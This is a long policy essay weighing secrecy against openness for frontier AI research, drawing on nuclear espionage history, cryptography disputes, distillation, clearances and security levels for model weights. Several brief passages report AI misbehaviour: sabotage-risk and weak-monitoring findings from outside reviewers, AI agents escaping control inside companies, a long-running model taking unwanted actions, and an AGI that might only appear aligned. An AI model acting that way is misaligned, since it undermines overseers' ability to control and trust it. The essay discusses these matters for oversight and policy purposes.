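The evidence on weights is much thinner. Harris and Harris report that insiders told them, in an investigation that ended in early 2024, that state hackers were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American company. The insiders are anonymous. The public incidents that the report lists in support include an attempt to trick OpenAI employees, the Google case and the theft of an encryption key from Microsoft, but none is a theft of weights. A skilled thief might leave no trace, however. In a passage that Aschenbrenner quotes,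 the investor Marc Andreessen went further and supposed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. Andreessen called this an assumption, and it should be treated only as one.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

People who want an AI Manhattan Project have to account for the espionage in the original. Soviet spies infiltrated the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, even though an army general ran it and it had guarded sites, background checks and strict compartmentalisation. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the main histories, puts the spies at less than 0.1% of the project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

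The two most important spies were physicists and communists. Klaus Fuchs had fled Germany after the Nazis took power, and Ted Hall offered to spy for the Soviet Union at 19. Soviet spies passed on, among much else, the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to expect execution if the first test failed, and getting the design from two sources reassured them that it was not an American trick.

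The design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western allies had tried to buy up worldwide. Without that ore, a simpler uranium bomb would have been slow and expensive to make, but the Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for producing plutonium. Similarly, a Chinese AI developer with stolen methods could do more with the chips it can still get under export controls. The history favours Aschenbrenner on this point, because a country that restricts materials loses part of the benefit if it lets the methods leak.

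The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean that the spies saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that they "saved much uncertainty". The essay leans towards Holloway's view because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. It adds that even a small gain may have had large effects. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

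Both sides can use these facts. Even during a world war, military control of the research failed to keep the most important design from a capable rival. But if Holloway is right, complete secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years, and Aschenbrenner would welcome a lead of that length.

Supporters can also argue that the project's security focused on the wrong threats. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty. He also worried a good deal about Congress discovering the budget. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared the job of catching spies. A modern project could avoid those mistakes, but the essay identifies another cause that it would have more trouble with. Many of the best scientists sympathised with the rival, and the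 project needed them anyway. Excluding suspects can backfire too. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

Stealing a bomb design is more like stealing an algorithmic secret than stealing a model's weights. A bomb design is a method, and the Soviets still had to build reactors and factories before they could use it. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough suitable chips, and can check that the file is genuine by running it. Stolen weights could therefore save a rival more time than the bomb design saved the Soviets, at least until the model was out of date.

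Even when spies steal methods, they can't take everything. The essay argues that spying matters most when progress depends on a few ideas that are easy to explain, and less when it depends on building ever larger models with known techniques. Experienced researchers also have a sense of which problems are worth trying, which is hard to capture in a document that spies could steal. The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about secrecy. According to Hatz, Ord argues that key ideas would leak even from AI companies with security like that of Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

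### When rivals find the same thing themselves

A secret also loses its value when someone else discovers it. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, thinks a science might be a candidate for secrecy if others are unlikely to find the information themselves, the potential harm is large compared with the benefits, and the controls work.

Classifying a discovery in encryption has failed before to stop others from making it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the method now called RSA, and GCHQ kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented the method in 1977 and published it. GCHQ revealed Cocks's work in 1997. Secrecy had delayed the public discovery by about four years at most, even though few people outside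 governments were working in the field. AI has far more researchers and much more money.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many mathematics and programming tests. Months before R1 came out, Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning, the general approach used to train o1, among the methods that American companies most needed to protect.

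Accounts differ on how DeepSeek caught up so fast. OpenAI had shown publicly that letting a model reason for longer improved its answers, and DeepSeek's researchers could have worked out the method from there. US agencies say the company also copied American models, but DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately train R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. There is no public evidence that anyone stole the method.

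The encryption weaknesses of 2026 suggest that discoveries made by AI models will be hard to keep to one laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, although outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. A third company with a comparable model might well find them too, even if the first two kept their results completely secret.

### Copying a model through its answers

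Rivals can copy much of a model's ability without a break-in. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of training their models on the outputs of American ones on a huge scale, a practice called distillation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, since at least late 2024. American companies restrict use of their models in China, so the six allegedly used resellers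 that disguise where requests come from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say that the Chinese government probably knows about it. But the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025 and long after R1. This is a reason to treat the advisory's account of particular models with caution, though it does not clear DeepSeek of copying other models.

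Distillation gives the copier the abilities that the developer is selling, but not the model's weights or training methods, although the model's written reasoning may offer hints about how the developer trained it. Classifying the weights and methods would not prevent distillation as long as the public could still use the model. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Even with these measures, copiers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, and developers only partly control how customers use it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this method as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

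Arnold's top tier would stop most distillation, because people without a security clearance could not use a model that was a state secret. But the model would lose nearly all its customers.

The scale of the copying is also at least mild evidence against regular thefts of model weights that benefit Chinese developers. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little need to send Claude millions of questions through disguised accounts. Chinese intelligence might, however, hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies.

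In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, although the size of the gap depends on the test. If China received every American advance overnight, its models should be closer, unless a shortage of chips explains the gap. The shortage also makes it hard to tell how much of the American lead comes from secrecy, because American companies have more computing power and would probably be ahead even if they published much more.

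### What a few months are worth

Supporters of secrecy can accept much of this and reply that secrecy only needs to delay rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one or two years, unlike a lead of one or two months, would give the United States time to spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligence was safe before going further. He also mentions Russia, Iran and North Korea, which might never build such a model but could steal one.

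The value of delaying a rival depends on what is kept secret. On Aschenbrenner's estimate of progress, a rival whose methods are six months old needs about 1.8 times as much computing power as the leader to get the same results. That is a handicap, but a rich state could overcome it by buying or making more chips. Protecting the weights of a model that can do AI research would matter more, because a few months of automated research might produce as much progress as several years of ordinary research.

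Some theoretical work supports the idea that a longer lead is safer. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are close together in the race. Spying increases all three. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a close race is sometimes safer, because a hostile competitor that is far behind may decide that cutting corners on safety is its only chance of winning. In both models, hostility increases the danger. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that preventing espionage would probably reduce the danger overall, though secrecy could also make AI systems harder to understand.

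The leader would still have to use its extra time for safety, and it might not. As a reader commented below the essay, if secrecy worked on both sides, neither country could be sure it was ahead. A cautious government would assume that its rival was at least level, so it would have little reason to slow down, even if it were actually a year ahead.

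## The case for keeping AI research open

Supporters of open research think the harm secrecy does outweighs any lead it could protect. They mean different things by "open". Some investors want developers to be free to publish model weights. Many safety researchers would keep the weights of the best models private, but want companies to reveal what their models can do and let outsiders test them. Academic scientists mostly want to publish their methods and results. All of them would object if the government had to clear AI research before anyone could publish it.

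### A technology with mostly civilian uses

A detailed bomb design is useful mainly to people who build bombs, while a better way to train AI models is useful to drug companies, schools and software firms as well as armies. A government that classified the training method to keep it from a foreign military would also keep it from all these other users.

AI also developed largely outside government. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, says in The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that AI may be the first revolutionary technology in a long time that the US government did not fund early on. The Biden administration studied whether to restrict the publication of model weights and decided in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. Buchanan thinks published weights clearly help innovation but admits users can easily remove a published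 model's safeguards.

Supporters of classification reply that being general makes a technology more dangerous. Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, not a special military one, to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recounts the case in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026).

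Nuclear science also had civilian uses, and in 1954 Congress let private companies enter the reactor business while keeping weapon designs secret. That compromise would be harder to copy for AI because the same model weights can help both a chemist and a hacker, whereas reactor and bomb designs are separate documents.

### Andreessen's account of classified mathematics

The best-known claim that American officials considered classifying AI research comes from the investor Marc Andreessen. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff in May 2024. Andreessen has described the meetings several times:

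- In November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials planned "full government control" of a few large AI companies and had advised him not to bother with start-ups, according to a transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*.
- In December 2024 he gave the journalist Bari Weiss the version about mathematics, in an interview published as The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said he had objected that people everywhere were already learning the mathematics behind AI. Officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to mathematics.
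- In January 2025 he repeated the story to The New York Times. In that version, which Mind Matters quotes, the officials said they would do it "if we need to".

Horowitz remembers the exchange a little differently. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he says he was the one who argued that restricting AI models meant outlawing some mathematics. He recalls that an official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and gave the nuclear physics of the 1940s as a precedent. In this version, the official claims the power to do this but announces no plan to use it.

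No official has publicly confirmed the remark. The New York Times played Buchanan part of a recording of Andreessen describing the meetings, but only the part about favouring large companies. Buchanan said they had met once and discussed start-ups and competition, and he pointed to the administration's record of encouraging competition. He was not asked about mathematics and did not mention it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also disputed Andreessen's account of the administration's approach, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*, which appears to repeat another outlet's story. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that nobody knew which officials Andreessen had met.

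In March 2026 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview, according to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026). His endorsement adds little evidence, because he did not work for the Biden administration and was using the clip to attack Anthropic for hiring former Biden staff.

Two people who were in the room agree on the gist, so an official probably did say something like this. But neither has produced a document, both invest in start-ups that government control would hurt, and Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump in the 2024 election. The Biden administration's actual rules were much milder. According to Buchanan, its strictest demand was that the top companies share their safety test results, which some chief executives estimated took one employee a day.

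Horowitz also wonders whether nuclear secrecy explains why fundamental physics has made so little progress since Einstein and von Neumann, though he admits he doesn't know what remains classified. His guess fits poorly with the history, because physicists developed the modern theory of elementary particles in the 1960s and 1970s and published it openly.

At a conference in November 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejected the argument that AI is "just math", according to *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024). A bomb design is "just physics" in the same sense, and governments restrict it because of what people can do with it. Andreessen has a better, practical objection that no government can take back mathematics already in textbooks, so classification could cover only new results.

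### Kokotajlo on building AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo worries more than Andreessen about what advanced AI could do, and opposes secrecy for that reason. He used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It published his argument, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, in April 2025. He uses "AGI" to mean an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task.

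He estimated that companies were already waiting three to nine months to announce new abilities. He expects the first company to build AGI to wait longer, because it will fear competitors and a public backlash. In the meantime it will use the system to build stronger ones. A few dozen people will then have to work out whether the system has the goals its makers intended or only appears to. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They will hesitate to consult outside experts, because each additional expert increases the risk of a leak.

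Kokotajlo expects arguments about AGI to be as serious as one during the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and correctly concluded that it would not. He expects the arguments about AGI to involve fewer calculations and more guessing. Scientists with security clearances sometimes made mistakes in their calculations. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody can know whether outside physicists would have caught the mistake.

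He used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, but the Soviet Union found out about it. He also fears that secrecy would give a few people too much power.

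Kokotajlo proposes only partial openness. Companies would keep model weights away from terrorists but publish their best internal test scores. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model they used internally. They would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe their work does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. Kokotajlo thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He gives no calculation for that range, and says he is not very confident in the argument as a whole.

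Aschenbrenner could answer that Kokotajlo assumes Chinese spying will succeed, even though military-grade security is meant to stop it. Announcing what a model can do can also help a rival, as the release of o1 may have helped DeepSeek. 10,000 outside accounts would give people trying to copy a model more ways to collect its answers, although the monitoring should catch some of them.

A safety case could explain how a company tests and supervises a model without revealing its training methods to competitors. Kokotajlo's plan would therefore reveal fewer secrets than publishing everything, while still allowing much of the outside checking he wants.

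### What outside reviewers have found

The safety argument depends on outsiders noticing things that insiders miss or play down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has tested this by reviewing AI companies' own risk assessments. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, including passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public text afterwards.

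METR wrote a second version of each review to cover changes that Anthropic made or planned after the first version. This suggests that outside reviewers can affect what a company tells the public about its risks.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of a report. After seeing them, METR, an outside reviewer, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of it. METR corrected that view, and could tell the public that the omitted examples mattered without revealing them.

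Supporters of classification can point to the same reviews as evidence that outside scrutiny and secrecy can coexist, since METR saw the unpublished material in confidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a similar exercise in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

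The government could give METR's reviewers security clearances so they could continue their work, but cleared reviewers need the government's permission to publish. If METR found that a company's monitoring was weak, officials could classify the finding as a vulnerability. METR could still advise the company and the government, but an official would decide whether anyone else learned of the finding.

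### A fault that OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught. The persistence that makes such a model useful also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It used the failures to write new tests and improve the model's behaviour on long tasks, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

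The case supports openness because other companies building long-running models learned that their own tests might have similar gaps, and academics could then work on better ones. It does not show outsiders catching what insiders missed, since OpenAI discovered the failures itself.

If the work had been classified, the project's cleared staff and the officials supervising it would have known about the failures. Other companies would have found out only if the government told them, and most academics not at all. Compartmentalisation might even have slowed OpenAI's own response. The failures appeared while people were using the model, and test writers had to hear about them before they could write better tests. Strict need-to-know rules could put the users and the test writers in separate groups.

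Arnold's plan deals with part of this problem, because companies in the middle tier would have to be open about safety while keeping weights and methods secret. Supporters of full classification can point to nuclear weapons, where Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore check each other's designs in secret. AI companies could do the same under government supervision. This would be a real check, but two laboratories have far fewer people than the whole research field, and both would depend on the same government for their work.

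Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published faults of its own. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes several problems that the company disclosed in August, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. But the companies chose to publish these cases, and without a count of the faults they did not publish, nobody can say what share the public learns about under the present system.

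### Goldwasser on encryption research

In December 2026, after news that AI models had found weaknesses in encryption, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing such discoveries carefully but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). Goldwasser is a Berkeley professor who directs the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing (World Economic Forum, *Shafi Goldwasser*). She wrote that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a discovery does spread, a pause gives defenders less time to prepare while others continue the research.

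In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world is already replacing its old encryption methods with new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers can discard a weak new method before banks and governments depend on it.

Open testing has exposed flaws in encryption systems. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for new American encryption standards, in about an hour on a single processor core, although it had survived years of public study. By contrast, the NSA kept the encryption method secret in its 1990s Clipper chip, which also had a built-in way for the government to read messages. The NSA employed some of the best cryptographers in the world, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher with a sample of the equipment, found a flaw in the design that let users defeat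 the government's access.

These examples are better evidence for studying new methods openly than for publishing attacks on old ones. Once a method protects millions of computers, publishing an attack helps criminals immediately, while owners may need years to replace the method. Goldwasser's call for careful disclosure allows for this. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay while withholding their own methods, so they agree with her that the research should continue but don't think they must publish everything they find.

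### Foreign researchers and security clearances

The American AI industry relies heavily on people from abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by MacroPolo, a research group that was part of the Paulson Institute, covers researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of those working at American institutions, about 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures are four years old and leave out people who do not publish, who now include many company researchers.

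The evidence about individual companies is weaker. TBPN Digest's *Zak Kukoff breaks down Trump's AI Action Plan, three executive orders* (2025) summarises an interview in which Kukoff, a commentator on Washington politics, said 75% of Meta's AI team were non-citizens on visas. The summary gives no source for the number.

Clearance rules exclude people based on citizenship, not birthplace or where they earned their first degree. A Chinese-born researcher with American citizenship can apply for a clearance, though family in China may make approval harder. Classification would therefore shut out a smaller share of researchers than the 63% whose first degrees were foreign. That share would still be large, and it would include some of the people companies most want to keep.

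The government has already ordered the kind of exclusion that classification would require. On 12 June 2026, RUSI reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The Congressional Research Service had mentioned this suspension without giving a legal basis; Lutnick presented it as an export control. Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily separate foreigners from Americans. Under classification, the company would have to separate them permanently inside its own laboratories.

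People eligible for a clearance would also have to wait for it. The average Top Secret case took about eight months in 2024, according to DCSA figures that exclude the slowest tenth. An interim clearance lets some people start sooner. But companies can't build up a reserve of cleared staff, and few researchers with other offers would want to spend those months on unclassified work.

Supporters of classification answer that governments can bend the rules for people they badly need. The Manhattan Project employed Enrico Fermi before he became an American citizen, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. After the war, the United States brought in German rocket engineers, some of them former Nazis, under Operation Paperclip. According to TBPN Digest, the Trump administration privately considered a similar effort to recruit the world's 50 best AI researchers. Under Aschenbrenner's proposal,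 only a few dozen people at each company would need to know about any one breakthrough. But Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists, so exceptions for talent can lead to the leaks that the rules are meant to prevent.

It is also unclear how many researchers would leave because of secrecy itself. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods private and still attract some of the best people in the field. When Google's work on Project Maven became public in 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest letter, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google still chose not to renew the contract. Researchers may tolerate a company's secrets more easily than a military employer, a ban on publishing anything and limits on where they can travel. Classification is much more certain to exclude non-citizens than to make large numbers of Americans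 leave.

### Start-ups and allies

A start-up that wanted to do classified AI work would need a sponsor to get a facility clearance, and it would probably need to show useful work to get a sponsor. Large companies that already sell to the government have both. They can also afford secure buildings and the staff to run them. The start-up would also have trouble hiring people away from these companies, because those people could not describe much of their past work.

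RUSI sees a similar advantage in the testing system set up by Executive Order 14409. A company that gives the government early access may gain an edge in contracts, and being a "trusted partner" may be worth more commercially than staying out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had by then left his official post, told Trump in May 2026 that voluntary vetting could become a de facto licensing regime and slow new models. If a voluntary system can have that effect, mandatory clearances would surely have a stronger one.

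Buchanan replies that AI favours large companies whatever the government does, because the best models need enormous computing power. Few start-ups could train a frontier model even if nothing were secret. But many start-ups build products on other companies' models, and classification would take away the best of those. Arnold would exempt low-risk models, so the damage would depend on which models his task force considered low-risk.

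Allied countries would lose access as well, and some are preparing for that. RUSI argues that the suspension of Fable 5 showed these countries they could lose a frontier model overnight. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The European Union is promoting home-grown AI tools. Countries that cannot afford this may turn to China, whose companies publish the weights of many good models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei is offering DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI does not object to limiting access to the most capable models, but it wants governments and companies to publish the criteria and let people challenge refusals.

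Classifying AI research could cut off even close allies, as happened with the atomic bomb. Supporters of classification say that the United States can share secrets with its friends, as it does with British intelligence. But although British scientists helped to build the bomb, Congress cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear information in 1946, even with Britain. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. The United States kept its secrets for a few years, but its secrecy led an ally to set up a separate weapons programme.

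### How much lead secrecy would have to save

If secrecy slows a country's research by a fraction f for T months, the country loses f × T months of progress. If secrecy also keeps rivals from gaining m months through leaks and copying, it adds to the country's lead only if m is greater than f × T.

If secrecy slows research by 15% for two years, the cost is 0.15 × 24, or 3.6 months. In that time the country does only as much research as it would otherwise have done in 20.4 months. Secrecy must therefore save more than 3.6 months of lead to be worthwhile. The cost changes quickly with the assumptions:

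| Slowdown | Over 12 months | Over 24 months | Over 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 15% | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 30% | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |

Nobody has measured f for a classified AI laboratory, but clearance delays give a rough idea of one part of it. If a fifth of a project's staff waited eight months to start useful work, and everyone contributed equally, the project would lose the equivalent of 1.6 months of work by its whole staff. Over two years, that is a slowdown of nearly 7%. Losing non-citizens would slow the project further, and that effect could easily be larger.

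The time secrecy would save is just as uncertain. If Holloway is right that spying saved the Soviet Union two or three years, airtight secrecy would have saved far more than 3.6 months. But DeepSeek caught up with o1 in about four months, although OpenAI had kept its method private. State secrecy has to be judged by the lead it adds beyond company secrecy, which might be very little against a rival that can work out the method alone. Secrecy may also fail. If it has an even chance of working, it has to save more than 7.2 months when it works to make up for the 3.6 months lost.

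The sum treats every month as equally valuable, although a month in which AI is automating AI research might be worth a year of ordinary work. It also assumes the rival's speed stays the same. Secrecy looks better if the rival mostly copies the leader, because the rival would then slow down too, and worse if the rival hires researchers excluded by the clearance rules, because it would then speed up. The sum leaves out delayed medicines, allies who buy Chinese models and faults that nobody outside the project can find. It also counts a slowdown only as a loss, although Kokotajlo and others who fear advanced AI would welcome one if every leading country slowed down together.

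## The case for secrecy limited to a few things

Limiting secrecy to a few things reduces its drawbacks. A government could guard the weights of the most capable models and a few dangerous findings, such as working attacks on hospital software, and leave researchers free to publish basic science and evidence about safety. Few researchers would then need a security clearance. Arnold's middle tier is close to this position, although he would also have the state protect new algorithms.

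American officials and scientists argued over a similar compromise between 1977 and 1985, first for encryption and then for university research in general. They tried several versions of it.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the ideas behind modern encryption. The NSA accepted that they had not used secret material but considered the technique classified anyway, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes.

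In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers and warned that the authors might be breaking arms export laws. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later decided that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman but could not go to prison for him. The lawyer also thought a professor could cope better than students with a long court case, so at a conference that October Hellman presented two students' work while they stood on the stage, and none of them was prosecuted.

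The government also used secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose the contents of a patent application. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received one in 1978 for an encryption device. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the order threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and gave no reasons, end date or way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received another order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders that year.

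Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, first sought a law that would restrict cryptography as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear secrets. The bill failed. A study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then considered compulsory review of papers, rejected it and proposed a voluntary system:

1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
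2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes or delay it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. The agency had never fully trusted it, because one "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do serious damage.

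The system was less voluntary than it looked. In early 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it themselves, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), a television programme. The NSA also had less visible ways to influence the field. It reviewed applications for research grants, and in the 1970s it pressed IBM to weaken a new national encryption standard. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try.

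Open publication seems to have done less harm than the NSA expected. Inman later said that foreign users adopted strong encryption slowly, so the agency lost less intelligence than he had feared. He said that in hindsight he would have asked how soon the researchers could get good encryption to American companies. This is one official's recollection, but it goes against the position he took at the time.

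### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The wider argument was about Soviet access to American science. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel that wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy.

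The panel recommended no restrictions on any university research unless the technology met all four of these tests:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
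- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For work that met all four criteria but didn't justify classification, the government could exclude citizens of certain countries from the project and ask to see manuscripts. It would then have 60 days to request changes but could not order them. If government-funded research would clearly lead to military products soon, officials should consider classifying it.

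A new AI training method in 2026 would easily pass the first test, and it might well pass the next two with China in place of the Soviet Union. Many methods would fail the fourth, because Chinese companies publish advanced models and papers. A method known to only one American company might pass, but officials would have trouble confirming that nobody in China had also found it.

President Reagan turned much of this into policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it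 should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

In practice, this meant a project was either free to publish or classified, in which case many universities would refuse it. The Pentagon later repeated the policy in a memo to the armed services, which the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

However, the directive makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned early on of a loophole in the directive and its cover memo. Export rules exempt the results of fundamental research only if the government does not review them before publication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security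 Concerns* explains. A university that accepted the panel's mild 60-day review could therefore lose its exemption. Anyone who wants a light review of AI papers today would have to fix this first, because otherwise a researcher who cooperated might face more restrictions than one who refused.

The directive also leaves out most frontier AI work because it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, whose results companies keep to themselves. It protects a federally funded university paper on training methods but not OpenAI's unpublished methods.

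### Five levels of protection for weights

The modern version of limited secrecy starts with model weights. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's study by the security company Irregular, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. Irregular's head helped write the study. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, with advice from 20 experts. The table shows which attackers each level should stop and some of the measures the paper adds for algorithmic secrets.

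| Level | Attackers it should stop | Added measures for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted disks, informal need-to-know rules |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated networks, review of publications, strict travel rules |
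| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Supporters of limited secrecy can draw a practical argument from the work of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who take no position on which methods a company should share. Protecting methods at levels 4 and 5 disrupts far more of the staff's daily work than protecting weights does, because methods are spread across code, messages and the staff's memories. The researchers suggest that a company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks the weights are at greater risk.

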